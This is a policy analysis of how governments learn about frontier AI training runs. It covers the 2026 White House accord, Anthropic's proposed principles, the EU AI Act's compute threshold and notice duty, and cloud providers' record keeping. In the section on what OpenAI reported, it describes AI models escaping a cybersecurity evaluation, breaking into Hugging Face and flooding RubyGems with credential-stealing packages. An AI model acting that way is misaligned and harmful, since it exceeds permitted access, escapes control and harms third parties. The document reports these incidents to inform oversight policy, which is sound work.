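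### Reports to the boardroom

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest clouds.

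Unlike the June order, the accord covers training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator then checks it again. The results go to an independent committee of the company's board, which has to make sure the company fixes any problems.

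So the accord could produce a very detailed account of a run in progress, perhaps more detailed than anything BIS would have received, but that account does not go to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so even a reader with access to two companies' reports might struggle to compare them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* for Axios, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

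Neither arrangement requires a company to tell the government a run's expected compute, dates or location. If a signatory began a very large run tomorrow, its directors might hear about it within days, while a federal official might read about it in the newspapers or learn of it when the company offered the finished model for review. A company that has not signed the accord does not have to report the run even to its own board.

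### Bringing the duties forward

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, recommended a much stricter federal law for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would close the gap in New York's revenue test. The law would require developers to publish regular risk reports, hire independent evaluators to review the reports, and protect their training systems from attack. The government could fine companies in proportion to their worldwide revenue, and could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

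Like the Senate bill, however, the power to block in the June framework concerned deployment. Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause in AI development but argued for slowing down enough to develop it safely, and outlined five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
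- Government agencies, or private testers with a government licence, would test models and audit companies. Officials could stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement.
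- Officials would set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a level without meeting them.

The requirement for an assessment before training is the most important one for anyone who wants a record of training runs. It would make companies document a run before it began, which no American law has required since the 2023 order. The assessment would be largely a forecast, because there would be no model to test. It could describe the expected compute, how the company would protect the weights, and what the previous model could do.

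It is less clear who would read it. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that describes the outline in detail, companies would share sensitive material with independent evaluators, regulators or both. If a law let a company give its assessment only to a private evaluator, officials might not know that a run was planned and so be unable to stop it. A workable power to block training therefore needs something like the notice that BIS proposed in 2024, with a date, an estimate of the compute and a named contact.

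Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the principles would apply to companies that develop models at or near the frontier. They would not cover a cloud company that only rented out a cluster, so officials would lose the second report that the 2024 proposal would have given them. The principles also recommend capability thresholds over caps on compute. Officials could, in principle, check a cap by counting operations. To enforce a capability threshold during training, they would need test results from the unfinished model, which the company's own evaluators would be best placed to supply.

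Anthropic unintentionally showed what a notice of a training run might look like when its essay disclosed that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The company delayed the run to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. If BIS's rule had been in force and the run had been large enough, Anthropic would have had to report the original plan by 15 October 2026, but BIS might not have learned of the delay until 15 January 2027.

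### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In a post quoted by Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, he argued that large laboratories can easily absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell only one family of models, but that businesses making many small custom models would find them much harder to bear.

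Sacks had already raised a different objection in September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that they already have a financial reason to be careful, because a customer or victim could sue them after a serious cyberattack. He also disputed the independence of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

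In reply to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei says the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", as quoted by HotAir. HotAir also quotes a rejoinder that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, although today's leading models use about 10^27 and California and New York both chose 10^26.

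The rejoinder is right that 10^25 operations is far below the frontier, since the hypothetical developer's 30,000 H100s would reach it in about ten days. But the June framework covers only companies that also meet a threshold for revenue or research spending, which would exempt almost any business Sacks might call small. His complaint would be much stronger if Congress adopted the compute threshold without the other one. The Axios column gives a reason not to exempt small models altogether, which is that people can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

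Sacks's argument about costs also applies much more to some of the five principles than to others. Hosting evaluators in the office and waiting 90 days between models would be expensive for any company, but sending a quarterly email about planned runs would not be, if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours was even roughly right. A legislator persuaded by the charge of regulatory capture could reject most of the outline and still support a duty to give notice.

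Voluntary slowdowns have a different weakness, which is that one company can delay its own run, as Anthropic did, but cannot make its competitors wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also wrote that only a law can ensure that every company complies. HotAir replies that an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, which publish strong new models almost every month. According to Zvi's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

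### Too weak to slow anything

Other critics think the outline would change too little. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under the plan. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

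Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using that model to improve future ones, a trial that Amodei presented as a small first step. He argues against stopping development on the grounds that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the company is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it should stop the car.

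Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, make a more damaging objection to the power to block training. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models case by case will fail, and companies will continue as before with official approval. If they are right, a risk assessment written before training would be of very little use as a judgement of danger. The facts in it would still be useful, since an official can record how many chips a company has reserved, and for which months, without knowing how to measure danger.

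Zvi, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that companies could not game. Zvi says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its real decisions. Evaluators embedded in a company might help, because they could compare its filings with what its engineers are doing. But Zvi reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

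Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agrees with much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. The one federal bill that Anthropic had promoted, a draft that leaked in the autumn, would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block models. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wants. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a response in which Cimino explained that some of Amodei's ideas were too new for the company to have put them into legal language. On blocking models, the aim was to let the Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal court stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards.

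That procedure would be slow for a run that takes 29 days. The November outline describes an administrative process instead, which could be faster. The outline would also leave states mostly free to pass stricter laws. Bullock has proposed that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes, so that Anthropic would have to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Democrats, who won Congress in November, plan to introduce several AI bills when they take control in January.

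## The EU duty to notify models above 10^25 operations

A company that plans to sell a model trained with more than 10^25 operations in the European Union must tell the European Commission about it, often before training ends. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. It resembles the notice that BIS proposed for the United States, but the threshold is one-tenth as high and the duty is part of a law, so a change of government alone would not end it.

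### From the presumption to the list

The AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations.

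The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.
2. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
4. The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can do the same if it discovers a model that the developer should have notified.
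5. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Article 55 applies once a model is in the class. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

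The notice should give the estimated training compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act but do not bind the courts. The imaginary developer would write something like 1.1 × 10^26, because the EU total includes the reinforcement learning planned for the autumn. It would not have to give the dates of the run, the location of the chips or the safety plans, most of which BIS would have asked about. The Commission can separately request technical documentation covering the architecture, the training process and the energy used.

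A developer that contests the classification has to prove its case. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. A promise to add safeguards will not help, because the Commission regards safeguards as managing a risk that still exists. The strongest argument is probably that the model is well behind the frontier. The Commission accepts that the most advanced models become more capable over time, and it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2027 could have a good case, while the imaginary developer's would be weaker. The Article 55 duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If it agrees, they end on the day it tells the developer.

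Designation is meant for models that the compute threshold misses. When the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities, the developer's duties start when it learns of the designation, and it can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But if a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, its duties date from the moment the model qualified, and the Commission can fine it.

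### When a developer knows

The Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before they start the main pre-training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. Erben and colleagues think developers are usually certain enough of the total one to three weeks before that run starts.

If the imaginary developer settled its plans on 25 May, the notice would be due by 8 June, a week into the run. Its 30,000 H100s would pass 10^25 operations around 10 June. A cluster just large enough to fall under BIS's proposed rule would reach 10^25 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation, so its developer could lawfully notify the Commission when the model was already well over the threshold.

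An official might argue that the imaginary developer knew much earlier, because reaching 10^25 operations on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about seven million chip-hours, less than 3% of the capacity that the developer reserved in January. The developer could reply that it had not yet decided what to train. The guidelines do not settle the point. It matters less for small runs, since a company planning 1.1 × 10^25 operations might honestly be unsure whether it would cross the threshold until the run was under way. The Commission therefore tells developers whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute. With the permitted 30% margin of error, a reported 9 × 10^24 operations could be almost 1.2 × 10^25.

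Erben and colleagues propose three notices in place of one. Developers would send the first after finalising their allocation of chips, typically three to four weeks before training, the second when training ended, and the third when the model was final. Developers would also report the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected utilisation and the basic architecture. Erben and colleagues admit that officials would learn little about risk from the first notice, because there would be no model to examine, but officials would learn the start date and the cluster, which the present notice lacks.

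The largest gap concerns models that nobody sells. The duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission does count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the EU. But a laboratory in California that used an unreleased model only to design its successor could plausibly say that neither condition applied.

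### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. If a developer merges the weights of several models, it adds together the compute for all of them. The rule excludes compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. It also excludes evaluations, red-teaming and the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

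The rule on generated data can greatly change the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A developer that counted only the updates to the weights would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The same problem arises with language models that learn by attempting problems many times, though usually on a smaller scale.

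The rule on distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is more lenient because a developer does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model. Suppose the imaginary developer uses its 400-billion-parameter model to write two trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. It then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The small model's total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold, even though it learned from a model that took 20 times as much compute to train. Counting the larger model's compute in full would be unfair to a developer that had distilled dozens of small models from it, but leaving it out means that a capable small model may never appear in a notice.

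Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower count that includes only computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers could also skip the details of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. This count would be easier to apply than the Commission's rule, but it would exclude the two trillion tokens in the example, since another developer could reuse them.

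### Changes made by another company

If a developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to the original total. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the company used more than a third of the original training compute.

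After pre-training, a third of the imaginary model's training compute is 3.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify the model, three times the amount that would make a new model notifiable, and stay below the Commission's limit. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is almost ten times lower.

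There is also good evidence that much smaller modifications matter. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases of institutions materially changing the capabilities of downloadable models with far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes it as preparation for the future.

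### How many models are above the threshold

The Commission appears not to have published its list by the start of December 2026, 16 months after the duty began. The Act does not require it to publish the notices, and the number it has received does not seem to be public.

The best substitute is a count by Epoch AI, which runs to mid-2025. It found 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. Developers had disclosed so little that Epoch rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. The total must be considerably higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by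 the end of 2028.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. That deadline applies to most of Epoch's 33 models and might explain why the Commission has been slow to list them, but it would not explain why models released since August 2025 are absent from the list.

A public list would also help the Commission enforce the duty, because a competitor or former employee who noticed that a powerful model was missing could report it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but people outside a developer currently can't easily tell whether it has notified the Commission of a model.

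### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could classify models but not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By comparison, New York's maximum penalty for an unregistered developer is $365,000 a year.

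The Commission's AI Office used the first of these powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests. One set covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. By October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, and neither set, as Mondaq describes them, was about failures to notify the Commission of large models.

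The AI Office also has more people to read the answers. The EU added 38 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

### What OpenAI reported

Article 55's duty to report serious incidents has been tested harder than the duty to notify. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about this breach, but it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian government health portal. This account comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident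 Reporting—If We're Lucky*, which argues that the law's wording may be partly to blame.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote that definition for finished products, before they added the rules on models. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, so a literal reader could conclude that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, but a court could disagree.

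An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the attack. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this model could not have triggered the duty by itself. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. If the internal model had been the only one involved, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for not informing the Commission.

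Accounts differ on when the Commission found out. Officials quoted by Financial Express said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during tests, both told them before going public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company blog post. The officials are more likely to be right about what the Commission knew, because they were in direct contact with the companies, but members of Parliament may well have learned of the attack from the blog post.

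All three of OpenAI's incidents happened before the Commission could impose fines, so they are little evidence of how companies will behave now. They suggest, though, that a vague duty produces reports mainly when a company wants to make them. Article 52 is stronger in this respect because it sets a numerical threshold. A developer can argue for months about whether an incident was serious, but it has much less room to dispute that a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations is above 10^25. Both duties have the same weakness over internal models.

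### Compute as a trigger

The best argument for a threshold based on compute is that officials can get the figure before the model is trained. They can't run benchmarks until after training or count users until after release. Compute also reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number. Since large runs are expensive, a compute threshold mostly spares small companies and universities.

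Training compute is also related to what models can do. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute generally predicted text better. The relationship is weaker for the abilities that worry governments. Compute roughly predicts a model's average score across many tasks, but it is a poor predictor of the score on any particular task. An official who learns that a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train can guess that it is broadly capable, but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

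More efficient training further weakens the relationship between compute and capability. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmarks, it estimated that the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a model below the EU threshold performed like one above it. DeepSeek-v2's scores suggested more than four times the compute it had used. As methods improve, a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable models.

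Reinforcement learning is a smaller problem for the EU than for most other regulators, because the Commission counts the compute used for it toward the total. But an operation spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model more than one spent on pre-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, while DeepSeek's R1 used about 20% of its compute after pre-training and improved disproportionately at reasoning. They say they probably would not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

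The EU's count, like other counts of training compute, excludes the compute a model uses to answer each question. Two companies with identical weights could therefore offer services of very different ability but have the same duty to notify the Commission.

Developers may also change their methods to stay below the threshold. Distillation is already a legitimate way to do this, as the 30-billion-parameter example shows, and a company that wanted to avoid Article 55 would have a reason to use it more. Conversely, Erben and colleagues worry that counting compute could discourage merging, a useful technique, because the compute of the merged models adds up faster than their abilities do.

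How much these objections matter depends on what the threshold is for. Compute is a good way to find large training runs but a mediocre way to find dangerous models. A factor of two or four matters a great deal to a company just below 10^25 operations. It matters little to an official who wants to know which companies are training models at 10^26 or 10^27, because running 30,000 chips for three months uses a great deal of compute even with every known improvement in efficiency.

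The Institute for Law & AI proposes that a company with at least one frontier model should report serious incidents involving any of its models. The proposal is for California, where the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The institute notes that public information does not show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold, and it expects models below the threshold to overtake today's best ones soon. A duty on the developer would cover both cases, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would.

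### Moving the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that a 10^25 threshold includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Of the 25 models with compute estimates in Epoch's table, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. But Epoch expected around 30 models to be above 10^26 by the start of 2027, so the higher threshold would not keep the number of covered models this low for long.

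They therefore also propose a twice-yearly review of how many models the threshold covers, how capable recent ones are and how quickly training is becoming cheaper. Cheaper training would be a reason to lower the threshold, while a shortage of officials to assess the models, or evidence that society has learned to defend itself against a given ability, would be a reason to raise it.

Another of their options is to tie the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its compute. If the leading models now use about 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. The Commission would learn the largest run's compute from developers' notices. However, a developer planning a run could not be sure which threshold would apply when the run finished, and one company's enormous run could raise the threshold enough to free its competitors from their duties without making their models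 any safer.

The AI Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 operations.

Raising the threshold would also mean fewer notices, because the same number triggers both the notice and the Article 55 duties. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may not deserve a full risk assessment, but a notice about it would take the developer very little time and would help officials follow the field. Legislators could keep 10^25 for the notice and apply most of Article 55 only above a higher threshold, or once tests had found a dangerous ability. They would have to amend the Act to do so. The duty to protect the weights should probably still apply from 10^25, since thieves could copy a model before anyone had tested it.

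## Cloud providers as record keepers and gatekeepers

New York's register, the EU's duty to notify and the proposed BIS rule all rely mainly on developers' self-reports, but the companies that rent out chips keep their own records of what each customer used. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies should also have legal duties, as a check on developers' reports and not a replacement for them.

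Governments already use private companies as record keepers and gatekeepers. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board, and banks screen their customers for money laundering. AI should be easier to oversee than banking in one respect, because only a few providers have enough chips for a frontier run and each of them typically serves several developers.

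### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects the building, the network and the software built into the hardware. The imaginary developer's model weights would be the main thing to protect. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a foreign state's hackers. They suggest that governments set a higher security standard for data centres that can train frontier models.

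A record keeper stores information about who rented what and when, but does not necessarily report it. The law could require the provider to give notice of every large run, or let it keep its records private until an official presents a warrant. Records that nobody reads at the time can still be useful later. If a model trained in 2027 caused an accident in 2029, investigators could use them to trace the model to the cluster it was trained on and the company that paid for it.

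A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what its customer has said. If a developer using 30,000 of the provider's chips told the government that it was training several small models, the provider could see whether the chips were working on separate jobs or a single one.

A cloud provider acting as an enforcer limits or cuts off a customer's access. The law could bar a provider from supplying compute for a run above a threshold until the customer proved it had notified the government. The imaginary developer would then need a receipt before starting on 1 June. Hadfield's proposed ban on using unregistered models would put similar pressure on developers, but only once they had a model to sell. A provider could enforce the duty to notify before training began, even for a model the developer never intended to release.

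Heim and Egan also point out, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, that a cloud provider can shut off rented compute at any stage, whereas a government cannot recall a chip that a company has exported. For now, though, a provider can only cut off a customer entirely, because stopping one particular model would require looking at the customer's code or data.

### Telling training from inference

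Providers collect a lot of information about their customers' computing jobs for billing and to keep the machines working. Heim and colleagues sort it roughly as follows.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Who the customer is |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it | The most compute the customer could have used |
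| Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job is training, and which machines share it |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | How much compute the job used |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Which model the customer is training, and on what |

A large training run is fairly easy to recognise from its chip use and network traffic. It uses tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network, and they stay about equally busy for weeks. The machines exchange results in a regular pattern. Unlike machines that serve users, they send little data to the internet and do not get busier when more people are awake.

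Some experiments suggest that software can do the sorting. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre, and the classifiers could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Other classifiers reached similar accuracy on other kinds of computing job, in some cases from electricity use alone. But the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so the results may not hold for a commercial cloud.

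Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, five of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time. It will probably find all five, but it will also flag about 50 other jobs by mistake. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers first declare what a job is for. The provider would run the classifier to check the declaration, and its staff would ask the customer about any mismatch before anyone contacted the government.

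Providers would also have to keep updating the classifiers they use to detect training as training methods change. Reinforcement learning, for example, is probably harder to recognise than pre-training, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving users. A customer who wanted to hide a run could disguise it, though this would usually slow it down.

### Counting the operations

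The simplest way to estimate a run's compute is from the chip-hours on the customer's bill and an assumed utilisation, but this is easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but a run of that size, length and utilisation would need only about 38,000. A provider that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some reportable runs.

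Measurements from the chips are more precise than billing data. Each chip has counters that record how many instructions it has executed, and the flow of data to and from its memory gives a second estimate. If the counters showed 40% utilisation during the imaginary run, the cloud company could narrow its estimate to about 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

That figure is still an upper limit for any one model. Developers also use their chips for experiments and failed attempts, and a whole project can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A customer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year might never have trained a model with more than 4 × 10^25. The provider's total is therefore poor evidence that a developer has broken a rule, though it is a good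 reason to ask the developer about its training runs.

### Checking the customer

These measurements are of little use if the customer is a shell company. Egan and Heim propose a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme that would require providers to establish who their customers are and who controls them. It would apply only to customers who use at least as much compute as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4.

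The cloud provider would collect proof of the customer's company registration, a list of its directors, and the name, nationality and home address of everyone who controls it or owns at least 25%. The provider would check these details against government records, ask what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer was subletting any of it. New York's 5% threshold for privately held developers would reveal smaller investors.

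The cloud company would usually check customers before they signed a contract. The imaginary developer's contract covers 263 million chip-hours, enough for about 3.7 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, so the company would know in January that it had to investigate. For customers who buy compute gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

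Providers would also report "high-risk" customers to the government. Egan and Heim list some clear signs of high risk, such as being on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Other signs require judgement, such as strong links to a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, or a request for much more compute than the leading models need.

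### What happened when banks did it

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. For more than a decade regulators did not enforce the rule, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Evasion also increased, as some customers began splitting their deposits to stay below the reporting threshold of $10,000 a day. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime.

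Fines have also led banks to report too much. Regulators may punish a bank for missing a money launderer but hardly ever for reporting an innocent customer, so compliance staff tend to file a report when in doubt. American financial companies now send the government millions of reports of suspicious activity a year, far more than investigators can follow up. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost the US financial sector $40.7 billion in 2022.

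A compute scheme should be much cheaper, because it would cover only a few providers and a small number of their customers. But providers would have the same incentive to over-report if the law required them to report suspicions. A cloud company's lawyers could easily decide that every customer with a Chinese-born director had "strong links" to China. A duty to report every customer above a stated amount of compute leaves much less room for over-reporting, since the provider only has to measure usage. The list would be short, and an honest developer would lose little by being on it.

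### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for American cloud companies and their foreign resellers. They would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity and tell the department when one trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The government could also have made a provider cut off foreign customers who had used the provider's machines for cyberattacks.

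The proposal covered only foreigners because it relied on a law that lets the president restrict dealings with them during a national emergency. Even a student in Brazil renting one small server would have had to prove their identity. Critics said the checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and drive customers to foreign clouds. Heim and colleagues prefer checks on the few customers who use enough compute for frontier AI, whatever their nationality.

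When the comment period closed in April 2024, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected final rules by the end of the year, in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. The department appears never to have issued them. The training reports lost their legal basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the identity checks went back to an order he had signed himself in 2021. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still describes KYC for the cloud as something both administrations have proposed.

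The same article gives an example of what a provider's report might have revealed. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud when American companies could not freely sell those chips to China. The public found out only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

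BIS returned to the subject on 16 November 2026 with a new chip export rule, which took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows the centre provides or will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or any of 19 other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

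BIS expresses the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. A chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers therefore has the same TPP at both. The threshold applies to the combined TPP of all the chips that such companies can use at one data centre, or at several that operate as a single pool.

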